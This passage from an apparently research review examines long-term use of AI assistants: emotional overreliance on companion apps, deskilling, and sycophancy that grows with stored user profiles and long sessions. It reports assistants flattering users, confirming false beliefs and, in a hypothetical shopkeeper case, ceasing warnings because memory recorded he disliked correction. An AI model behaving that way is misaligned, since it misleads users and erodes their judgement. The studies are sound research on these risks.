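Trials fix how much participants use an assistant, and they recruit people who may have no interest in a companion. Studying conversations that users chose to have avoids both limits, but researchers can't control who uses what. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, analysed 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, after removing those that were only role play. They defined emotional overreliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the user's autonomy. They looked for 14 behaviours that might indicate it and, separately, for harm connected to the AI.

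At least one of the behaviours appeared in 72 histories (63.2%), and observable harm in 12 (10.5%). The first figure sounds alarming until one looks at what it includes. The most widespread behaviour, in 58 histories, was treating the AI as a genuine companion, for example by asking about its life as a spy. The next was sharing details of one's private life. Both are what companion apps are for. More telling signs were much rarer:

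| Behaviour | Histories, out of 114 |
|---|---|
| Seeking comfort or emotional support from the AI itself | 16 |
| Letting the AI settle emotional judgements | 13 |
| Saying that only the AI can meet a need | 5 |
| Saying there is no need to talk to other people | 5 |
| Returning compulsively | 1 |

A few relationships were far more intense than the rest, and an average over all users would hide them. Five histories contained 61% of the messages that showed any of the 14 behaviours. One woman told her AI partner that it had helped keep her alive, felt guilty about not spending enough time with it, and worried that it had lost interest in her.

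The list of harms is broad. It includes the anger of a man who told Replika about his wife's affair and was asked his name in reply, which reflects bad design rather than dependence. The list also counts "dependency" as a harm, so overreliance and harm overlap partly by definition. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that one causes the other.

A greater difficulty for a study of long relationships is that most of the histories are short. Only 63 of the 130 donors in the wider dataset had usable dates in their files. Half of those histories spanned less than about two and a half hours, and the median donor had two sessions. A few ran for many months, which raised the average to 92 days. Behaviours that appear within an evening may matter, but they are not evidence of an effect that builds up over a year.

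The researchers also tested whether open-weight language models could find these behaviours automatically. At least one set-up passed their threshold for 12 of the 14. The models missed every case of the other two, which were saying there is no need for other people and returning compulsively. These two had only six cases between them, but they are among the behaviours closest to dependence. A program would find compulsive returning more easily in login times than in the words of a message.

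Detection would be harder in real conversations than in the test because the target behaviour is rarer. One in five test messages showed it, while deference to the AI on emotional matters appeared in about 0.7% of users' messages. A detector that catches 90% of cases in the test, with 90% of its alarms correct, wrongly flags 2.5% of ordinary messages. In 10,000 real messages, it would catch 63 of 70 cases and raise about 248 false alarms, so about one alarm in five would be correct. The test deliberately included some ordinary messages that were hard to classify, so the real rate of false alarms could be lower. Even so, a developer would do better to look for repeated signals from the same user than to act on a single message.

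### Attachment, addiction or neither

Some psychologists think that researchers in the field use clinical terms too loosely. Dolan reports on a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in which a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo applied strict definitions to 12 studies of robots and chatbots. They concluded that people do form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies do not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. To count as addicted, a person would have to lose control of their use, let it crowd out other priorities, or persist despite conflict and real harm, so needing a chatbot's reassurance is not enough by itself.

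The review is small and, by its own description, not exhaustive, but its argument about definitions is sound and applies to the trials described here. The British trial used one question to measure sadness at parting, which is one of the four marks of attachment. It also asked whether people wanted to discuss their problems with the AI, which is close to a second mark, but it did not test for a secure base.

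The trials were also poorly suited to detecting addiction. Participants in the British trial were paid to talk for a set five to ten minutes a day, so they could not lose control of their use during a session, stay up all night or miss work. It is therefore only mildly reassuring that the trial found no severe dependence. The trial could also easily miss a rare harm, since one that affects one person in 1,000 would affect only about two participants.

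Other researchers do describe dependence on chatbots in terms of addiction. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose treating intensive chatbot use within a framework for behavioural addiction, because such use may help destabilise people already vulnerable to psychosis. Their paper is a viewpoint based on emerging clinical observations, which can show that a problem exists but not how common it is or whether the chatbot caused it. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares users' grief and anger after Replika removed erotic role play to withdrawal, but accepts that the reaction may not be a diagnosable condition. Grief is a poor test of addiction, however, because people also grieve for friends and pets.

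Part of the dispute is about how to define dependence. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, found that studies of AI dependence have multiplied without a common framework. One definition they collected describes addiction to generative AI as excessive attachment together with difficulty stopping. Two researchers could interview the same user and disagree about whether she is addicted if one used that definition and the other required loss of control and real harm.

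Emotional dependence on an assistant can be a long-term risk without meeting the criteria for addiction. There is evidence from Britain that a warm manner makes some people want more conversations with an assistant while enjoying them less. This is relevant even if none of them is ill, though the average effect over four weeks was modest and most of the people would have been fine either way.

*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, distinguishes people who depend on what AI can do, and would be content with any comparable assistant, from people who depend on one particular companion and would find no comfort in a technically equal replacement. It proposes that difficulty adapting to the loss of that one relationship might predict lasting distress better than either general dependence on AI or the strength of the bond. To test this, researchers would have to measure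 all three before a product changed or closed, then follow the same users for long enough to distinguish those who were sad for two weeks from those who were still struggling months later.

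## Does long use displace other people and the user's own skills?

People can lose other sources of help by relying on an assistant, even if they never become attached to it. Suppose Priya, an office worker, used to ask a colleague for help whenever a spreadsheet went wrong. The colleague took 15 minutes and an assistant takes 5, so she switches. A year later, the colleague no longer knows her files and would take 40 minutes. The assistant is no faster than before, but its advantage has grown from 10 minutes to 35. Displacement happens when the assistant takes over a function, the user turns to the alternative less often, and going back becomes harder. The alternative can also be the user's own ability, as it would be if Priya forgot formulas she used to write herself.

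The opposite could also happen, because the assistant saves Priya time that she might spend having lunch with the same colleague. Researchers could find out which effect is larger by taking assistants away from people who already use them.

### Two weeks without an assistant

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked the main assistants' websites, and the researchers checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Few participants were looking for a companion. About 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

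Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. A change of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The 14-day group also met more people in person and felt better supported. The groups did not differ detectably in working time, mood or general well-being. Two weeks after the block ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

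Some participants described displacement directly, saying they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of using an assistant. But participants mentioned this in only 7.7% of the written answers, and reported little or no change in their social lives in 42.3%. Others said they had more free time or fewer distractions, which might also happen if they gave up a different app.

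Participants knew which group they were in, and people who are giving something up may make a point of seeing friends. The 14-day group could earn $80 for complying, compared with about $6 for the one-day group. This may be why only 14% of the 14-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 26% of the one-day group. Correcting for the uneven dropout gave similar results, but 29% of the original participants were missing by the later follow-up, so the 0.16 figure is less certain. At that point, the 14-day group also said they were still using AI less, but the usage records some of them shared showed no clear difference. The trial included only people willing to stop for $40 a week, so it may have missed the most dependent users.

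### Longer tenure, larger effect

The fall in loneliness was larger among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer (an interaction of −0.109, p = 0.021). It was unrelated to how much time they spent using AI each day (0.002, p = 0.965). If Zhao and colleagues measured tenure in standard deviations, as is common, the effect at average tenure was about −0.10. For someone one standard deviation above average it was

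−0.099 − 0.109 ≈ −0.21,

and for someone one standard deviation below average it was about zero. A longitudinal risk could produce this pattern, and a study that recorded only minutes per day would miss it.

However, the researchers could not randomise tenure, because people's past use was already fixed. They grouped people by tenure and intensity of use before randomising, so that the 14-day and one-day groups had a similar mix of both. This allows a fair test of the block among long-term users and among newer ones, but it does not show that tenure caused the difference between them.

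People who joined ChatGPT early may be more likely to work alone at a screen, and so have more to gain from two weeks of asking other people for help. Early users who disliked it may also have left, leaving the people whose routines it fits best. Participants also reported for themselves how long they had used ChatGPT and how much time they spent on it each day. People probably remember roughly when they opened an account better than they can estimate their daily minutes, and a poor measure of daily use could hide a real relationship.

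The result also fits only part of the displacement account. Loneliness fell more among long-term users during the two weeks, but they should have struggled more if long use had made it harder to go back to other people. Their friends and colleagues were apparently still available, so the assistant may have reduced contact without doing lasting damage to the relationships.

### Does a flattering assistant make other people less satisfying?

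An assistant might also change how users feel about the people in their lives. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) describes a three-week study that randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship.

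People who used the sycophantic version still leaned slightly towards friends and family over the AI for advice, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among people who used the neutral version. They were also less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 (d = 0.20, or a fifth of a standard deviation), but they spent about as much time with other people (d = −0.03).

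A likely reason is that the sycophantic AI made people feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for the neutral AI. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to a sycophantic AI felt less need to discuss the same problem with someone close to them and expected that being understood would take more effort.

These effects are small, and the shift in advice-seeking appeared early and persisted, with little sign of growth over the three weeks. People did increasingly feel that the AI understood them, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations. The neutral version was also less affirming than many ordinary assistants, because a second model removed validating language from its replies. The results therefore show the effect of adding sycophancy, but not the effect of using an assistant compared with using none.

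This difference in design may explain why Zhao and colleagues found a change in social contact and Ibrahim and colleagues did not. People who lose access to an assistant have a reason to ask someone else, while people whose assistant only changes its manner can still ask it.

Social skills could fade as well. Gu, Chen and colleagues suggest in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* that people who get used to giving an AI curt orders may treat other people the same way. They cite experiments in which all participants worked with the same model, but some believed it was a human. Those who knew it was an AI were more demanding and later judged an unrelated person's work more harshly (d = 0.24). Gu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how long such effects last.

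### A year of chatbots and loneliness

Over time, lonely people may turn to chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or both. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. In each of the four surveys, 26% to 30% said they used chatbots socially, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Social use includes asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

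Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots socially more often four months later. People who increased their use also tended to feel more isolated in the next survey. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, less connected people still tended to use chatbots more later, but chatbot use did not predict a fall in connection.

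Their measure of isolation was a single question, which is a reason for caution. Elizabeth Dunn argues in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that the broader measure reflects a more stable self-image, which a few months of chatbot use would probably not change. That is plausible, but the single-question result could also be a fluke. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory. The order of events does not prove cause either, since a slowly failing marriage could lead first to chatbot use and later to isolation. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

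Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk with invented characters, often for company. They reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the link is small. A one-standard-deviation rise in intensity of use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, which in turn went with a fall in well-being of only about 0.02. The researchers measured chatbot use and time with people in the same survey, so they cannot show which changed first.

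Chatting with an AI can replace human contact without being as good for the user. The Association for Psychological Science describes a trial in which students talked to a supportive chatbot, talked to a randomly chosen student, or wrote in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and the chatbot reduced it no more than the journal did. But in another experiment, people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it. An assistant can therefore increase human contact if people use it to prepare for conversations rather than avoid them.

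### Do experts lose skills?

An expert who stops practising may get worse (deskilling), while a novice who always has help may never become good, a problem that The Next Web's *Never-skilling* names in its title. The most discussed evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark possible growths on the screen. The system is not a conversational assistant, but researchers can test how well doctors do when it is switched off.

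In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI in the three months afterwards, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

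The patients examined after AI arrived were also slightly younger and more often male. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found 31% lower odds of detection. But they did not report how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect detection, as Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that other measures did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is only partly convincing, because the average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of about 20% that narrowly missed statistical significance. But the number of advanced adenomas, which matter more, did not change.

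A newer Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer and found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
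|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their apparent gain after it was removed disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor performed each examination. The three who had found polyps least often at the start performed only 56 of the group's 476 examinations after the removal, which raised the group's average. The experienced doctors performed about equally well at every stage. AI had not helped them, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

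The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they worked without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may be temporary. A doctor who expects AI to mark growths on the screen may look less carefully on days without it, but still know how to look. The two results could also reflect a similar effect. The confidence interval for the change in odds runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise for experienced Norwegian doctors and from a 47% fall to an 11% fall for the Polish doctors, so a fall of 11–24% would fit both.

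### Do beginners fail to learn?

The evidence that AI can stop beginners from learning is stronger. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. Those with AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading code and finding errors in it. InfoQ (2026) reports that the participants were 52 mostly junior engineers, and that the AI group scored 17% lower on a quiz taken after two tasks. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

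Scores seemed to depend on how people used the AI. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write their code scored below 40%. However, participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked the conceptual questions. The trial also covered only one short period of learning, so it cannot show whether the AI group would have caught up after several months on the job.

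*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) covers a much longer period, using 30 months of records for 26,811 Chinese secondary school students who started using AI at different times. Suppose Lin starts in September and Wei in March. If Lin's marks fall by 8 points between August and February while Wei's fall by 2, the estimate is that AI lowered Lin's marks by 8 − 2 = 6 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without AI both students' marks would have changed by the same amount.

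After students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished in 30% less time. But their scores in monthly exams, which they took without AI, fell by 20% within six months, a decline that a teacher who looked only at homework would have missed. Scores fell by 18% in the high-school entrance exam and 24% in the college entrance exam, and the full loss appeared only after about two years.

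Strömberg and colleagues found that the losses were concentrated among the roughly 80% of AI users who finished their homework very quickly with high scores, apparently because they were outsourcing it. Users who spent about as long on homework as non-users lost little, which suggests that missing practice does more harm than AI itself. But students reported their own AI use, as The Decoder notes. Losing interest in school might also lead a student both to start using AI and to do worse in exams.

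Experiments support the explanation based on practice. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted access to AI did better in maths practice than students who never had it, but did worse than them once the AI was taken away. An AI tutor designed to guide students largely prevented this harm.

### When is it sensible to let a skill go?

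Losing a skill is not always bad. Few people regret being unable to do long division quickly, because a calculator is nearly always available and rarely wrong. Whether it makes sense to delegate a skill depends partly on how often the person will have to manage without help.

The colonoscopy figures show how to work this out. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose the AI gives that gain whenever it is on, and costs 6 points whenever it is off. If doctors use it for a share q of patients, overall detection improves when

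8.1q > 6(1 − q), or q > 6/14.1 ≈ 0.43.

The doctors would find more adenomas overall, despite getting worse without AI, if it were available for more than about 43% of patients. But if the doctors in those trials were already worse without AI because they had been using it, the true gain over their original ability would be only 8.1 − 6 = 2.1 points, and AI would have to be available for more than about 74% of patients. If AI gave experienced doctors no gain, as in Norway, nothing would offset any loss of skill.

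The same reasoning works less well when doing a task brings benefits besides its result. A man who asks an assistant for his mother's soup recipe instead of calling her may get a better recipe, but he misses a conversation with her. Comparing the recipes would not reveal that loss. He may be happy to give up the call, or he may not notice for a year that they hardly speak.

Delegating a task is also riskier when people need the same skill to check the assistant's work. An experienced programmer who lets an assistant write routine code can still recognise a serious mistake, at least for a while, and may regain lost fluency with practice. Someone who never learned to find errors has no skill to regain, and may have to accept the assistant's code without knowing whether it is right.

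## Who defers to whom as the relationship lengthens?

Even users who can check an assistant's work may do so less over time, and the assistant may become slower to challenge them. The shopkeeper described earlier checked fewer of the assistant's tax answers each quarter. The assistant, whose memory contained a note that he disliked being second-guessed, stopped warning him about his spending. Researchers have mostly studied these changes separately, by testing models with and without a user's history and by looking at how people's use of assistants changes with experience.

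### What a stored profile does to advice

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave models a user's real conversation history and then asked them for personal advice. For two weeks, 38 students in the United States used a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask an AI. Each student had one continuous conversation, averaging 90 questions.

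The researchers then gave five models ten new questions, each of which described a personal conflict and ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The questions came from a Reddit forum where readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong, so a reply counted as sycophantic if it did not even hint at a fault. The models answered with no context, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile, a summary that a model had extracted from those conversations.

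| Model | No fault found, without context | Change with conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

The changes are in percentage points, so Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault in 30% of its replies without a profile and in about 75% with one. Llama's figures are less reliable because it produced gibberish with 38% of the students' histories, which the researchers had to leave out.

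A profile contains less information than the conversations it summarises, yet it had a much larger effect on three of the models. The profile came with an instruction to personalise replies, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts. Two other results support their explanation. Agreement did not depend detectably on how well a model had understood the student's personality. Some models also became more agreeable after reading unrelated conversations with no personal details, with increases of 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini.

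Political explanations followed a different pattern. Students rated how closely the models' explanations of topics such as immigration and taxes matched their own views. On average, access to the conversations made no difference. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations moved a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views on a four-point scale. This kind of mirroring depends on knowing the user, so it would probably grow as an assistant learns more.

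The study by Jain and colleagues does not show that mirroring grows with longer use, because it compared having a user history with having none and did not compare two days of history with two weeks. The researchers expect longer use to produce stronger mirroring, but most of the change may happen as soon as the first profile exists, perhaps within days, with little added afterwards. They built the memory profiles with a simple method from earlier research, and commercial systems may behave differently.

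Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a profile from that of a long history. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to draw inappropriate agreement from an assistant talking to a particular invented person, and tested 14 models under 13 conditions. They did not count agreement with a valid claim against a model. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the right person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A profile of someone else made little difference, which suggests that the facts about the user matter.

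A long conversation without a profile raised inappropriate agreement less, by 1.70 to 2.55 points. The increase appeared even when the conversation came from a different person. A technical conversation of the same length, about maths, science and coding, lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points, so length alone does not make these models more agreeable.

The profile added 6.97 points on its own but only 1.82 when the same person's long conversation followed it, perhaps because the conversation revealed much of the same information. If real products behave similarly, the hundredth stored fact about a user will change an assistant's advice much less than the first few.

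All 14 models agreed more with a matching profile, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from people who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from people who seemed open to it. A stored note that someone dislikes correction might have a similar effect in every later session, though the study did not test that.

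Software that selects memories for an assistant may make it more sycophantic than the full chat history does. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports tests of five models with three memory systems that developers can add to an assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave sycophantic answers 1.6% of the time with the chat history alone and 40.2% of the time with one of the memory systems. GPT-5.2's rate on science questions rose much less, from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

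One possible reason is that a memory system keeps the user's opinion and drops the discussion around it. Suppose a woman says in March that index funds are a scam, and the assistant explains why she may be mistaken. In October she asks where to put her savings, and the software retrieves only her opinion. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes this kind of failure, in which an old memory influences an answer that should be based on evidence or newer information. A test that checks only whether the assistant flatters opinions in the current message would miss it, because her October question doesn't express one.

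### Giving way in long conversations

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 involved changes to memory as well as thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI first said it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A few days later, it added that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Later experiments make a broad effect more plausible, but they did not use ChatGPT's own memory.

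The company had not tested the update specifically for sycophancy before launch. It has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process.

Assistants can also start to defer to the user within one long session. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT's safeguards work better in short exchanges, and parts of its safety training may weaken as a conversation grows. The model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, then give a harmful answer many messages later. Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that the company's latest models were over 95% reliable on a set of difficult long conversations.

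Long sessions and long relationships need separate tests, because starting a new chat removes the hundreds of messages that may have weakened the safeguards but doesn't clear the assistant's memory. The model can also miss a warning sign from the previous chat, such as the user mentioning wanting to hurt someone. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes tests of how well a model handles such earlier warning signs. After OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 Instant short notes about them and trained it to use the notes, its rate of safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. These gains are hard to judge without the starting rates, since a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

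These tests concern emergencies. Even the longer published tests of ordinary disagreement cover a single conversation. *SPINE* (2026) pressures a model for up to 25 turns, which might take a user half an hour, and adapts each challenge to the model's last reply. An earlier benchmark stopped at five turns.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured agreement and flattery in models by release date and found no substantial upward trend. This result and the small effects for GPT 5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus suggest that developers can limit sycophancy. But the published memory tests stop at models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, and companies have since released newer ones.

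### Do users hand over more of their judgement?

The largest study of the user's side comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?* They used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for three ways in which people might lose hold of their own judgement:

- Beliefs: the assistant confirms something false, such as a user's theory that colleagues are secretly following him.
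- Values: the user lets the assistant decide moral questions, such as whether her partner is a bad person.
- Actions: the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending messages to a girlfriend exactly as the assistant wrote them.

The researchers call this "disempowerment potential" because they can seldom tell from a transcript what a person really values or does afterwards. They do not treat deference itself as harmful, since a patient can sensibly defer to a doctor. The most common kind of severe potential, for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

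In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. However, approval was well below average when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that users had acted against their own values, while it stayed above average when there were signs that they had adopted a false belief. People can mark an assistant down for harm they notice, but they usually don't notice when they have been misled.

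Sharma and colleagues also found, in more than 500,000 rated conversations, that such potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Risky topics became more popular, but the rate also rose within those topics. The sharp rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, though the increase continued gradually for months.

The rise could reflect growing trust among existing users, a change in who leaves ratings, or a change in how openly people discuss their problems. Better models could also raise the share of worrying conversations without changing their number. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 400 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model cuts those complaints to 150, the 50 worrying conversations make up 6.7% of the remaining 750, up from 5%. The researchers could not tell which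 explanation was right.

The main limitation for studying long relationships is that each conversation was analysed separately, so users could not be followed from one to the next. If 1,000 people each had 300 conversations a year, a rate of 0.076% would mean that about 228 of the 300,000 conversations carried severe potential for distorted beliefs. If these fell at random, about 204 people would have at least one in a year, and few would have more than two. But a single person could also account for all 228. The published rate is consistent with both patterns, even though the first would call for a better model and the second for someone to notice one user in serious trouble.

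Studies that follow the same people find that trust develops in different ways. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time although they knew it was imperfect. By contrast, *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) reports that people's appreciation and use of conversational AI surged at the start, and that later failures seemed to do little to lower their opinion of it. If this early surge is typical, a study that recruits people after a year of use will miss the most important change.

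*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) questioned people in three waves. For difficult problems, use of AI rose from 50% to 74%, while people's confidence in their ability to verify the answers fell from 85.7% to 68.1%. The paper interprets this as trust growing faster than the ability to check, but the fall in confidence could also be a healthy correction if people had overestimated themselves at first.

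None of this shows that people who trust an assistant stop checking it. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that researchers have carried this assumption over from older automation and have not directly tested it in everyday chatbot use. A user can trust an assistant and still look up a date, because doing so takes ten seconds.

### Approving an agent's work

Checking is easier to observe with programming agents, because users can approve or stop particular actions. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, reads and edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask permission before each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let the agent run without individual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more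 than 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of steps at which users interrupted the agent rose from about 5% to about 9%.

Trust and vigilance therefore appear to rise together. According to Anthropic, this is because beginners approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, notes that part of the change may come from people adjusting the settings once they know the product. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more eager to delegate from the start. An interruption shows that the user was watching, but they may not have caught a mistake.

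Users who know more about a task can also delegate more of it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rated each user's knowledge of the task from the transcript. An expert's instruction typically led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's. A user who can judge the finished work has less need to approve each step. Novices' sessions showed firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or above. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

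Approval can also become a reflex. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans. Approving 97% of requests is reasonable if at least 97% of the commands are safe, so the company ran a more direct test. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

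That decline happened within a single session, so it looks more like fatigue or habit than trust built up over months. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, with nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic published the result to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which became the default for new sessions on several plans in August. Users on those plans now leave routine approvals to the check from their first day, so their own approvals will be less useful for studying how deference changes the longer someone uses an assistant.

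### How much trust has an assistant earned?

Checking less often is sensible if the assistant has a good enough record. Suppose the shopkeeper compares 50 tax answers with the official guidance and finds no errors. He starts with no idea how accurate the assistant is, so he treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior). If the true error rate is p, the chance of 50 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^50. Combining this with his starting assumption gives

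P(error rate > p) = (1 − p)^51.

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/51) ≈ 0.057. He can be 95% sure the error rate is below 5.7%, and his average estimate is 1/52, or about 1.9%. A longer record would justify more confidence.

| Checked answers, all correct | 95% sure that the error rate is below |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24% |
| 50 | 5.7% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Whether he should keep checking depends on how serious a mistake would be. Say a check takes three minutes. If a wrong answer would lose him an hour, skipping the check loses him 0.019 × 60 ≈ 1.1 minutes on average, so he can reasonably skip it. If a wrong answer could lead to a 20-hour tax inquiry, skipping the check loses him about 23 minutes on average, and he should keep checking even after 50 correct answers.

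The calculation assumes that the error rate stays the same, but the company may replace the model, or the shopkeeper may start selling abroad and ask harder questions. Suppose the error rate rises to 20% when he is checking one answer in 20, chosen at random. The chance that any given answer is both wrong and checked is

0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01,

so he finds the first error after 100 answers on average. By then he has also relied on about 19 wrong answers without knowing it. There is a 13% chance that he will still have found nothing after 200 answers. If he checked one answer in four, he would find an error after 20 answers on average, having missed about three. A good record can therefore justify fewer checks, but never none, and a change of model is a good reason to check more for a while.

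These figures are also optimistic because they assume that every check catches any error present. Asking the assistant to explain its reasoning or to answer again is quick, but the same model may repeat its mistake. People also tend to check answers that look odd, which doesn't help when a wrong answer looks as polished as a right one.

People's trust does not follow the formula closely. If the error rate is constant, two errors in 50 answers are equally strong evidence of unreliability whether they come early or late, but *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* cites experiments with repeated legal decisions in which the timing of errors affected trust. Giving extra weight to recent errors can be reasonable, since they may be the first sign that something has changed, but letting a good first week outweigh bad results months later is harder to defend.

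An assistant's record also applies only to the kind of question that produced it. Fifty correct answers about tax are weak evidence that it can judge whether the shopkeeper should open a second shop, and there is no official guidance to check that advice against. If he follows the advice because the assistant has always been right about tax, he trusts it more than the evidence justifies.

A user's track record can justify an assistant's deference to him. If a business owner has often predicted correctly what his customers will buy, the assistant has good reason to accept his next prediction. His dislike of being corrected is not a good reason to accept it, though a memory system could store both facts side by side.

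### When each kind of deference feeds the other

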